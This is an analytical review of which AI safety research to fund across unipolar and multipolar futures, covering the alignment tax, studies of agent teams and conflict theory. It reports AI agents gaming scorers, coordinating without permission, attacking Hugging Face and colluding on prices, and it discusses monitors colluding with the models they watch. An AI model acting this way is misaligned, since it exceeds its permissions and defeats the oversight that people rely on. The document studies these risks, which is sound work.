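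How the safety tax changes as systems improve also matters. The essay *safety tax functions* separates problems that people solve once from problems that need more and more safety work as capability rises. If a problem needs solving only once, a leader can solve it and publish the solution, which everyone who follows can use with almost no extra work. If the work keeps growing, each competitor must do it again for every new model and may be tempted to skip it. Many problems probably need a large initial effort and a smaller permanent one. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models competitors who divide their spending between safety and performance, and also finds that their response to cheaper computing power depends critically on how fast the cost of safety rises with performance.

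Measurements of today's alignment tax differ, partly because researchers count different things. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as the general performance a model loses in safety training, and treats the loss as inevitable. Its evidence includes work by Lin and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback reduced models' ability to translate, understand texts and answer questions. When Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples, the set that improved safety more also reduced general ability more. *EvalSafetyGap* concludes that such studies measure separate parts of the trade-off and don't justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), developers can recover part of the loss, and the tax is sometimes negative, meaning the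 safer model is also more capable.

The alignment tax includes compute as well as lost ability. In that paper's experiments on models with at least three billion parameters, evaluation used 45 to 71% of the chip time, not counting the work of finding the failures. If evaluation takes about half the effort, more efficient training methods can't bring the tax near zero by themselves. Competitors could share the work of evaluation if they trusted each other's tests, so better evaluation may also reduce the tax.

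An agreement or law that binds every competitor also changes how low the alignment tax has to be. If all of them must accept a 10% tax, none falls behind the others because of it. The tax has to be near zero only where developers can't coordinate, so a funder can support methods that lower the tax, work on enforceable agreements, or both. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic's problem really is one of collective action, the company should by its own logic push harder for regulation.

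### Agendas that can do harm

Some research prevents harm in one future and causes it in another. Safety methods often make models more useful, so a developer that keeps one secret may pull ahead. Suppose a new way of supervising AI systems is worth 1 point in either future because it prevents accidents, but it also makes its owner five percentage points more likely to dominate. If a funder thinks the owner's dominance would be 20 points better than the alternative, the method is worth another point. If the funder thinks it would be 20 points worse, the two effects cancel, and at 30 points worse the method does net harm. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how two funders can agree completely about a method's safety benefits and still disagree about whether to fund it.

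If the owner publishes the method, its advantage over rivals shrinks, but every developer may then move faster. The Singapore Consensus warns that supervision methods for very capable systems could help companies build AI that people can't reliably monitor. It also identifies "areas of mutual interest", research that competitors can share with little harm to their own position, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for sales. One example is a filter that keeps instructions for biological weapons out of training data. Such work suits funders who disagree about which developer should lead, because it gives no developer much of an advantage.

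Information security has the same problem. Strong protection for model weights stops criminals from stealing them, but it also helps a reckless leader keep its monopoly.

Research that makes AI systems better at cooperating can also be either helpful or harmful, depending on who cooperates with whom. In a multipolar future, agents that make and keep agreements could help their principals avoid a damaging conflict. In a unipolar future, the same skills could help a monitoring model collude with the model it watches. If a monitor that would otherwise catch 90% of harmful actions used these skills to cover for the other model half the time, it would catch only 45%.

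This harm requires a monitor that doesn't share its principal's aims. An intent-aligned monitor with the same skills would report the problem, so whether cooperative AI research helps or does harm depends on progress in single-agent alignment as well as on the number of powerful AI systems. The danger also exists in multipolar futures, where agents from different companies could collude at the public's expense. A funder can reduce the risk by giving priority to research on agreements that people can read and check, rather than research on private channels between agents.

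### Multi-agent work in the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus lists interaction between AI systems as a research priority, though not among its most urgent ones. The 2026 edition, which followed a May meeting in Singapore, covers technical research in four areas: risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. Trustworthy multi-agent interaction is one of seven topics on how to build a safe system, alongside truthfulness and safer open-weight models.

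The executive summary lists three lines of work as critical after the past year's events: preventing misuse, making open-weight models safer, and testing and controlling AI that resists oversight. Interaction between agents is not among them, but it appears in a list of priorities for agents in the economy, which recommends attacking groups of agents to find their weaknesses. The document records what many people agree on and doesn't divide a budget, so a topic's inclusion is only modest evidence of how much money it deserves.

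The Consensus separates agents that work for one user from agents that serve users with different interests. A team with one user needs safe ways to delegate and communicate, and ways to stop one agent's error from spreading to the rest. Agents with different users need cooperative skills that lead to safe outcomes, resistance to hostile agents, and safeguards against harmful collusion. Safe delegation within one user's team would be useful even if a single developer dominated, while the value of safe bargaining between different users' agents depends much more on power being spread out.

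On both counts, practice lags behind research. Multi-agent researchers have shown that they can build or train AI to cooperate more reliably, but according to the Consensus, these techniques have yet to carry over to frontier systems. Developers don't currently train language-model agents to deal strategically with competing or hostile agents. The evidence that such training works therefore comes mostly from simpler systems, and a funder would be paying partly to find out whether it transfers.

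A companion report on managing the risks of AI agents describes how companies instead restrict their own agents. Anthropic limits how many layers deep its agents can delegate and how many can run at once in a session, and Tencent Cloud gives each agent its own operating system kernel so that one agent's failure can't spread to others on the same machine. These measures contain accidents inside one company's system but do little about a bad bargain between two companies' agents. The report concludes that no single party can handle failures that build up across many deployments.

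### The agendas by future

The last column of the table applies the robustness test. Where an agenda passes only in part, it names the part.

| Agenda | Payoff in a unipolar future | Payoff in a multipolar future | The payoff disappears if | Independent of who else has a powerful system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | The dominant system pursues its principal's aims | Each principal controls its own system | Developers find it too costly to use | Yes |
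| Alignment methods with a high tax | Useful if a careful leader is far ahead | Little, unless all competitors agree to pay | The lead is shorter than the delay | No |
| Interpretability | Reveals hidden flaws while people can still correct them | Each developer can check its own model | Simpler methods work as well | Yes, for a developer's own models |
| Evaluation and auditing | Informs the leader and those who oversee it | Also lets rivals check each other | Models recognise tests, or nobody acts on the results | The testing is, but the decision may not be |
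| Information security | Stops a theft from creating a rival | Slows the spread of dangerous systems | An equally good model is free to download | Only against a developer's own AI |
| Shaping dispositions, such as less spite | Less needless harm to people | Fewer wasteful conflicts, if most developers do it | Later training undoes it | The training is, but the size of the payoff isn't |
| Useful safety methods that one developer keeps secret | Safer systems, but a stronger leader | Safer systems, but one developer may pull ahead | The owner is reckless, in which case they may do harm | No |
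| Cooperative skills | Better teamwork, but monitors may collude | Fewer conflicts, but agents may collude against the public | The systems are misaligned, in which case they may do harm | No |

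## Multi-agent research that pays off even if one developer dominates

A company or state that won decisive power would probably still run a very large number of copies of its AI. If general ability came from networks of weaker agents, as the patchwork hypothesis predicts, the winner would also depend on those agents working well together. Some multi-agent research might therefore be useful even if no rival survived. How much of it would be useful depends on whether copies of one model behave like separate agents.

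Copies of one model can hold different information, and they often fail to pool it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested groups of four copies of a Claude model on choices between two options, for example in hiring. The facts that all four copies knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one copy knew favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running other models. A single copy with all the facts was right almost every time.

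Copies also tend to act alike, which causes trouble when they share a scarce resource. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Neither test included a rival company.

A dominant developer could avoid many of these problems by giving each task to one agent, but it would probably get less done, because teams often achieve more than single agents.

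### One agent against a team of copies

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compares a single agent with a team running on the same model across 12 tasks. Ten tasks asked for a consulting proposal and two for working software, and in each the business goal conflicted with good conduct. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average did better on the business goals but worse on conduct. Single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher than teams' on a seven-point scale of how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

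Some of that gap arose because single agents refused more often and a refusal counted as perfect conduct. Among proposals that engaged with the client's request, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 proposals blind also found a gap, though their scores agreed only moderately with the automatic grader's. Shen and colleagues don't claim that every model behaves this way.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied five Claude models to find the cause of the gap and ways to close it. Every agent in a team ran the same model and worked towards the same goal, with no rival or saboteur, so the set-up resembles conditions inside a dominant developer. In the software tasks, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave them to eight programmers, who couldn't message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

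One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each program on 100 patient records, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. Even a perfect program could treat only 14 of the 28 patients with sepsis within that budget. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

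The other software task was to recommend 50 out of 90 news articles, half of which were misinformation. The goals were at most 5% misinformation and at least 5 million views. These goals conflict too, because the false articles mostly drew more readers. Even the 50 most popular articles would have reached only about 4.3 million views, and 72% of them were false.

The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were genuine. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's average score was than the single agent's.

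| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, a 59-point gap means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. Yet the same model had the smallest gap on the news task. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the team's results on a different task.

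The ten consulting tasks gave weaker results. Teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote less ethical proposals than single agents did when both used Opus 4.1 and, to some extent, Opus 4.7. The gaps were smaller for the other models. When the instructions put business first, the gap on Opus 4.7 was a little under one point out of seven. The comparison leaves out many runs that produced no proposal, including 124 of 150 single-agent runs on Sonnet 4.6. If those agents were refusing, the comparison makes single agents look less ethical than they were.

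### Diffusion of responsibility

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each can assume that someone else will act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it explains much of the gap. Each agent in a programming team works on its own part, and none checks whether the whole system is safe. An agent that notices a problem may leave it alone because it is in another agent's part.

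To test this, the researchers had another Claude model check the records of each run for whether any agent tried the finished program on real data, saw that it was missing patients, and attempted a repair. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on sepsis. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

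On the news task, they account for only 16% of a 12-point gap, and that share could be due to chance. Teams noticed the misinformation in only about 7% of runs, compared with 27% for missed sepsis cases.

The 84% does not prove causation, because the researchers assigned the team structure at random but only observed the three behaviours. Something else, such as a generally cautious approach in some runs, might have produced both more testing and a better score. The model that judged the records also had access to each run's outcome. Requiring it to quote evidence for every judgement limits the resulting bias but may not remove it.

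If the explanation is right, it is hard to trace the fault to any single agent. A programmer agent that keeps to its assigned part is following instructions, and developers have good reason to train for that, since an agent that rewrote other agents' work whenever it saw fit could also be dangerous.

The most reliable remedy combined two changes. One programmer became the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and authorized to change any part of it. The project manager also wrote a specification of the system's safety goals and shared it with everyone before work began. On the sepsis task, the safety lead alone raised the team's score by 26 points on average, the specification alone by 15, and the two together by 32, more than the 24 points by which a single agent had outscored the team. On the news task, the combination raised the score by 8.5 points, about two thirds of the single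 agent's advantage. In the consulting tasks on Opus 4.1, appointing an ethics lead from outside the chain of command also worked.

Other sensible measures did not reliably close the gap. These included telling every programmer that it was personally responsible and having other agents review the work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A shared chat helped some models on sepsis.

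Two features of the study limit what a funder can conclude from it. First, its target was the behaviour of a single agent. That target is a choice and not a correct answer, because the goals conflict and a team that catches more sepsis cases also spends more money. Second, all five models come from Anthropic. A dominant developer might have a different family of models, and the gaps vary widely even within this one. The method of comparing a team with a single agent may therefore be useful for longer than any particular remedy.

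### The July 2026 incident

People had set up the teams in those experiments, but in July 2026 a much larger group of agents formed without anyone's permission. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, and each was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on one internal OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the whole group came from a single developer.

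Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer. The attack grew out of that search, mainly as a way to find out how the scorer worked. Agents took on specialised roles, and one gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others. METR thinks the group reached several results that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone.

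Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand took part. METR describes one agent that refused to join.

The incident shows that one developer's agents can organise themselves on a large scale, so a developer without rivals would still need to know how its agents behave in groups. The incident is weaker evidence that multi-agent research would have prevented the attack. Better single-agent alignment might have stopped it earlier, because agents that wouldn't cheat on an impossible task would have had less reason to look for each other. Ordinary security that kept the agents apart might also have stopped it.

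METR didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. It relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long records, and those agents made mistakes. METR is also unsure how much of the coordination helped, since the group had not found a general way to trick the scorer by 13 July, the end of the period it investigated. And because the incident involved no second principal, it provides hardly any evidence about bargaining between rivals.

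### Safe parts, unsafe whole

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review by Anderson published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, discusses the Hugging Face attack and two other cases. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, separate copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated without permission, and a hacking group used teams of Claude agents for espionage. Anderson concludes that safety is often non-compositional, meaning that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily safe. For example, if each agent can spend at most $1,000, a thousand agents can still spend $1 million.

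This claim is easy to defend because it is qualified with "often", and because one good counterexample is enough to show that a property doesn't carry over. Besides the Shen study, Anderson cites work showing that agents that each accept correction can form a group that doesn't. The three incidents are weaker support because the agents in them may not have been safe to begin with. Anderson points out that OpenAI's agents probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. He adds that it is unclear how strongly they influenced each other, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring during the tests. The Foundation exists to promote this kind of research and used the review to recruit for it, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

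Anderson also argues that failures are likely to be correlated, because whatever misleads one copy of a model may mislead the rest. He therefore recommends monitoring a group with a different model from those in it, ideally one from a different family. This would be harder in a unipolar future, where a developer with no serious competitors might have to either use a weaker outside model or train a separate family of its own just for monitoring.

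### Sorting the topics by number of principals

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, divide uses of AI agents into three tiers:

- Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent.
- Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules.
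- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole.

With each step, an organisation loses some controls and faces new kinds of failure, such as those caused by conflicting incentives. The risks are cumulative, so the problems of singular governance also occur in the other two tiers. Research on those problems therefore passes the robustness test, because it is useful whether or not anyone else has a powerful system.

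These tiers differ from polarity, since a dominant developer that rents copies of its AI to competing businesses would create federated governance in a unipolar future. But they suggest a way to sort research topics, by considering whether a problem would remain if one organisation could rewrite the instructions of every agent involved and switch any of them off. A problem that would remain can arise with only one principal, while one that would mostly disappear requires several.

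| Topic | Needs several principals? | Value if one developer dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of many copies | No | High, since people would have to supervise a huge number of agents |
| Cascading and correlated failure | No | High, since most agents would probably share the same flaws |
| Shared specifications and clear responsibility | No | High wherever agents divide up work |
| Conflict between agents with incompatible instructions | No, but one principal can end it by changing the instructions | Moderate |
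| Price fixing by sellers' agents | Yes | Low, unless the developer rents agents to competing sellers |
| Bargaining between rivals | Yes | Low |
| Credible commitment between states or companies | Yes | Low, except in the years before one side wins |

The middle rows are the hardest to classify because conflict and collusion can both happen among copies of one model. In an Anthropic pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they could talk privately, and they matched each other's prices even without private communication. The agents came from one developer, but the harm depends on them working for sellers who are supposed to compete.

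Anthropic also told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. The copies soon treated each other as saboteurs and tried to lock one another out. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but with two older models most ended by force or not at all. A single principal can settle such a dispute by correcting the instructions if it notices in time, but two states that want the same territory will still disagree even when they understand each other perfectly.

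Research on credible commitment loses most of its value if one developer dominates, because that developer can enforce agreements. Two companies that rent its agents could rely on it to hold them to a contract, much as they rely on a court today. The developer's own promises to the public would still need a guarantee, but that is mainly a problem of law and political institutions.

### What the sorting does to the numbers

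The earlier calculation for the thousand researchers tried both zero and 0.1 as the value of multi-agent work in a unipolar future. Zero now looks too low, though nobody has measured the right figure. Suppose that topics that need only one principal are worth 0.1 in either future, and that topics that need several are worth 0.2 in a multipolar future and nothing in a unipolar one. Together they are worth 0.1 in a unipolar future and 0.3 in a multipolar one, and the 0.3 is the same as before.

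| Chance of a multipolar future | Best number on one-principal topics | Best number on several-principal topics | Best number on single-agent alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89 | 18 | 893 |
| 50% | 83 | 83 | 833 |
| 90% | 78 | 141 | 781 |

The best number of people for one-principal topics hardly changes as a multipolar future becomes more likely, while the best number for the other multi-agent topics rises almost eightfold. A funder who gives a multipolar future only a 10% chance should assign 107 people to multi-agent work, compared with 29 if that work had no value in a unipolar future. The dispute about polarity therefore matters more for which multi-agent topics to fund than for the total number of people to assign to them.

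These results depend on the invented figure of 0.1. At 0.02, the best number of researchers for one-principal topics would be 17 to 19, still more than the roughly 10 in 1,000 who seem to do any multi-agent safety work now. A low figure would be reasonable if the problems turn out to be easy to solve. For example, appointing a safety lead takes only a few lines of instructions, and any developer can copy the idea.

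A dominant developer would also do some of this work itself, since companies already have commercial reasons to stop their own agents from interfering with each other. Anthropic staff took part in both studies of teams described here. But the failures in those studies would mostly have harmed other people, such as patients and readers, while the teams in the Shen study served the business goals better than single agents did. A developer without competitors would lose few customers over such failures.

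## Whether single-agent alignment replaces multi-agent research or needs it

The calculation for the thousand researchers added the values of single-agent and multi-agent work as if they were independent, but success in single-agent alignment could make multi-agent work more or less valuable.

Two kinds of research are complements if progress in one raises the marginal value of the other, and substitutes if it lowers it. Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of effort, given the effort people already make. In the notation of the earlier model, V is total value, x is single-agent effort and y is multi-agent effort, so ∂²V/∂x∂y measures how the value of one more unit of multi-agent effort changes as single-agent effort grows. The two are complements if this derivative is positive, substitutes if it is negative, and independent if it is zero, as it is for the earlier formula, V =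 A ln x + B ln y.

A multi-agent project complements alignment if it does more good among aligned systems than among misaligned ones, and substitutes for it if the reverse is true. Let *a* be the chance that alignment succeeds, *g*₁ the good the project does if alignment succeeds, and *g*₀ the good it does if alignment fails. The project's expected value is *a* × *g*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *g*₀. Raising *a* by ten percentage points changes that value by 0.1 × (*g*₁ − *g*₀), which is positive for a complement and negative for a substitute.

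### Two conditions for conflict research to matter

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving advanced AI, published an argument in 2022 about when technical research on conflict between AGIs would make a difference. The argument covered only conflict that none of the systems' principals would endorse after proper reflection. If two governments knowingly order their systems to fight, the fault lies with the governments, and neither intent alignment nor better bargaining software would solve the problem.

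Conflict research has value only if two conditions hold. First, capable systems must sometimes fail to avoid costly conflict on their own. Second, intent alignment must be either insufficient, so that aligned systems still end up in conflicts their principals would reject, or unnecessary, so that conflict research can help even if alignment fails. The Center asked only whether the value of conflict research is above zero, but its second condition also shows how conflict research relates to intent alignment research.

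| Would aligned systems avoid the conflict anyway? | Can conflict research help if alignment fails? | Relation to single-agent alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Conflict research is redundant |
| Yes | Yes | Substitutes |
| No | No | Complements |
| No | Yes | Depends on where the research helps more |

These conditions are easy to meet, since few people would claim that either is impossible. The Center expects people to disagree mostly about how likely and how large the various conflicts are.

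### Why capable systems might fight

War usually leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made beforehand, so it is puzzling that intelligent parties ever fight. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of the Center's 2022 argument, Clifton builds on Fearon's explanations of war to list the possible causes of conflict.

One cause is private information that a party has reason to hide. Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. B is either weak, with a 10% chance of winning, or strong, with a 70% chance. A strong B would fight rather than accept less than 50, because war is worth 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 to it. A weak B would give up the whole territory without a fight. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is weak, it expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82 from demanding everything and 50 from an even split. So A demands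 everything and accepts a 20% risk of war. If war comes, A can expect 10 and B 50, so a split of 45 to 55 would have been better for both. B could prevent this by proving its strength, but the proof might expose military secrets.

Parties may also be unable to make credible promises. If A expects B to become much stronger, A may attack now, even though B would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength. Two countries might agree to draw lots for a holy site they can't divide, but the loser would then have no reason to accept the result.

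Miscoordination is different because it can happen even when promises are believable. Two systems might each commit to punishing any rival that offers them less than 60% of some resource. Each commitment may be sensible given what that system expects of the other, but the two demands add up to 120%.

Finally, a party may have preferences that make conflict attractive, such as spite. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival indefinitely than settle for less than the deal it wanted. Clifton thinks the extreme versions are unlikely, but mild ones make the other causes worse by leaving fewer deals that both sides prefer to war. Suppose A knows that B is strong in the territorial dispute. Any deal that gives A between 10 and 50 is then better than war for both. If each side also subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own, that range shrinks by two thirds, to between about 23 and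 37.

Clifton argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, this list covers every way parties that maximise expected utility can end up in a conflict they would all prefer to avoid. Real AI systems may not be that rational. In an Anthropic test, three copies of one model rewriting the same program fought because each misunderstood what the others were doing, so the true list is probably longer.

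### Would advanced systems solve cooperation themselves?

Allan Dafoe, lead author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the view that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. If the hypothesis is right, the Center's first condition is not met and most research on AI conflict is wasted.

This idea is worth taking seriously because software can do things that people can't. A system could give its rival a copy of itself to inspect. Two systems could also make a treaty binding by jointly building a successor whose only goal is to carry out the treaty.

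Sometimes parties would reveal their strength without any such arrangement. The strongest gain by proving their strength, since weaker rivals then give in. Everyone assumes that those who stay silent are weaker, so the next strongest gain by proving theirs too, and so on. This breaks down if a party can't prove its strength without also exposing a weakness. In that case the systems could let their copies examine each other and report back only what is needed to reach a deal. Clifton cites a proof, from a 2022 paper with DiGiovanni, that if parties can disclose information on condition of an agreement and can commit to that agreement, they always have a stable outcome available that wastes nothing.

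The main obstacle is early strategic pressure. Redesigning a system to be transparent enough for rivals to inspect takes time. If a developer leads by two months and the redesign takes three, it ends up a month behind unless its rival does the same. Both might be willing to redesign their systems if each could trust the other to do it, but the redesign is meant to make that kind of trust possible. Early systems may also be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can design successors or examine a rival's inner workings. Until then, they might handle disputes little better than people do.

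The other obstacle is that even very advanced systems are limited in how credibly they can make commitments and disclose information. A system's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that a rival could learn it only by running simulations that take a lot of computation, and the rival may have no way to check that the information is genuine. Systems that are better at making commitments can also still make incompatible ones. They could adopt fallback procedures for when their commitments clash, but these help only if they are compatible with each other.

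Partial progress can also make things worse. Clifton warns that making commitments more credible could encourage more threats, and says some of the Center's internal modelling supports this. Suppose a blackmailer demands 40 and threatens damage worth 100. Nine targets in ten pay if refusing would cost them more than 40 on average, and one in ten never pays. If the blackmailer carries out only 30% of its threats, nobody pays, so it has no reason to threaten anyone. If it carries out half of them, nine in ten targets pay, the tenth refuses, and 5% of threats end in damage. If it always carries them out, 10% end in damage. But if the targets who never pay could also prove that they won't, the blackmailer would leave them alone and the damage would stop.

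*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same theory of bargaining to conflict between people and AGI, and finds that failures of information and commitment are especially likely. People have trouble measuring what AI systems can do and working out how they reason. This is only indirect evidence about conflict between AI systems, which may understand each other better than people understand them, especially if they share a base model. But it suggests that people will struggle to use the fastest ways of building trust between AI systems, because they would have to rely on AI to check whether an inspection had worked.

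Even if the hypothesis is right about very advanced systems, the period before they exist could therefore still be dangerous. Research done now is most likely to help during that period.

### Aligned systems that fight anyway

The strongest reason to think that alignment is enough is that an aligned system should ask its principal before it starts a war. The Center argues that a conflict no principal would endorse requires two failures at once. The system must either lack a skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what its principal wants in a dispute, and consulting the principal must fail to correct the mistake.

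The Center describes several ways this could happen:

- Developers in a hurry might deploy systems that can't reveal information or make credible promises, and later find that they can't replace them. The systems may be perfectly loyal and still have no way to reach a deal.
- A system might unintentionally change what its principal wants. A minister who has taken an AI adviser's advice for two years may approve a threat that would once have seemed reckless. For this reason the Center asks what the principal would have endorsed when the system was deployed.
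- A catastrophe might leave the principal unable to intervene, so that the system acts on a mistaken guess about the principal's wishes.

An AI system is likely to misunderstand its principal because disputes bring out biases in human behaviour. People in negotiations often assume that whatever the other side gains, they must lose. A system that learned from such behaviour might conclude that its principal enjoys seeing others lose. Most people have also never thought through how to reason about threats, so a system could be wrong about how its principal would want it to do so, even if it is right about how bad the principal would consider a war.

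The Center doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are. They seem most dangerous when decisions have to be fast. Consultation should catch many of the mistakes if a system can wait a day for an answer, but there is no time to consult when it has to respond to an attack within seconds.

Experiments on teams of agents don't settle whether single-agent alignment can replace multi-agent research. Srinivasan and colleagues and Shen and colleagues found that teams made up of copies of one model can behave worse than a single copy, but as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out, no such study shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Better single-agent alignment might fix the problem if small flaws in each agent caused it, but not if well-aligned agents behave badly together.

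Another objection is that, even if aligned systems might fight, people should leave the research to them. Once aligned AI assistants exist, they may do research far faster than people can. At ten times the speed, they would do a year of today's work in about five weeks. The Center therefore recommends putting off the questions that can wait. It gives priority to preparing the people who will supervise the first aligned systems, for example with a manual on which kinds of reasoning about threats and commitments to encourage or forbid. Such a manual would be useful only if it existed before the systems made commitments they couldn't take back.

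### What conflict research can do if alignment fails

Some conflict research may help even with misaligned systems. The Center doubts that anyone could teach a misaligned system the finer points of bargaining, because a system that behaves well only to get through training has no reason to keep what it learned. Crude tendencies such as spite are more promising targets, because a system may pick them up before it starts faking good behavior.

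If a developer trains two AI security systems together and keeps whichever scores higher, training rewards spite, because a system gains 2 points on its rival by taking an action that lowers its own score by 1 and the rival's by 3. The developer could remove this pressure by scoring each system on its own performance. The competition rewards harming the rival whatever goal each system ends up with, so the developer can foresee the problem without predicting those goals exactly. Human evolution is a partial parallel. An observer might have predicted from the competition between people that they would sometimes want to harm each other, even without being able to predict what they would value.

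This argument has a gap, because spite towards one training partner causes trouble later only if it becomes spite towards rivals in general. The Center thinks this is more likely if a system trains in several environments that reward spite, because "find out what the other one wants and spoil it" is a simpler rule than a separate one for each environment. There is little direct evidence for either claim.

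Successful alignment should remove unwanted spite anyway, so this research substitutes for alignment. The two also overlap, as the Center acknowledges, because using adversarial training or interpretability to find conflict-seeking behaviour is alignment research aimed at one kind of misalignment. People who think nothing helps once alignment has failed would put *g*₀ near zero and reject this part of the case.

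### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) formalize the relation between alignment and cooperation in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, each of several principals hands all decisions to its own agent, and the agents then interact. The principals and agents all have preferences about the outcome, which may differ.

The researchers explain the ideas with a mammoth hunt. Two groups of prehistoric people each choose between gathering fruit and hunting a mammoth, and they share whatever they get. If both gather, the outcome scores 2. If one group hunts alone, it catches nothing, and the score is 1. If both hunt, the score is 10. An outcome's loss is the best possible score minus its own, so the loss is 8 if both gather.

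The groups want the same thing, but they can get stuck gathering if each expects the other to gather, because hunting alone is worse. Let *p* be the chance that the other group hunts. Hunting is then worth 10*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), and gathering is worth 1 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*), so hunting is the better choice when *p* is above 10%. Many real disputes need far more trust than that.

Now suppose that each group sends a robot instead. There are three ways for the robots to disappoint their owners:

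- If the robots want exactly what their owners want but each expects the other to gather, the loss of 8 is a failure of cooperation.
- If the robots work together perfectly but prefer fruit to meat, they gather, and the same loss of 8 is a failure of alignment.
- If the robots hunt together but agree that one group gets a single steak and the other gets the rest, both groups may still do better than by gathering. The robots have nevertheless given one group's wishes much less weight than the other's. Sourbut and colleagues treat this as a failure of calibration.

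Calibration is the least familiar of these, and it can go wrong even when every agent ranks the options exactly as its principal does. Suppose option X is worth 10 to one principal and 0 to another, while option Y is worth 1 to the first and 4 to the second. X has the higher total, 10 against 5. If the second agent scores everything three times as high as its principal does, the agents see totals of 10 for X and 13 for Y, and choose Y. Switching to X would hurt the second principal, but the two principals together get only half the value from Y that they would have got from X. Adding up scores like this assumes that one person's benefit is comparable with another's, which philosophers dispute.

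### The theorem

Let L be the principals' loss, meaning the gap between the best average result available to them and the result they get. Theorem 1 of the paper puts a ceiling on it:

L ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r\*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + R

The sum before the bracket is the alignment term. There are n principals, each with one agent. IAᵢ measures how closely agent i's preferences match its principal's, from 0 for exactly opposite to 1 for identical. m̂ᵢ is the strength of that principal's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance between preferences.

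The cooperation term, which contains r\*, measures how far the agents fall short of w\*, the best average they could achieve by their own standards. Their average in the worst stable outcome is w₀, and w_ε is the corresponding average for agents that make mistakes. An outcome is stable if no agent gains by changing only its own choice. CC is the agents' collective capability, the share of the gap between w₀ and w\* that they close by working together.

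R is the calibration term. Let rᵢ be the strength of principal i's preferences divided by the strength of its agent's. If all these ratios are equal, r\* can take the same value and R is zero. R can also be zero if the agents all have identical preferences.

The proof first replaces each principal's preferences with those of its agent, which adds an error that grows with their disagreement and gives the alignment term. This leaves a weighted sum of the agents' own losses, with the ratios rᵢ as weights. The proof then splits that sum into a part with the common weight r\* and a remainder, R. Finally, it uses the definition of CC to put an upper bound on the agents' average loss.

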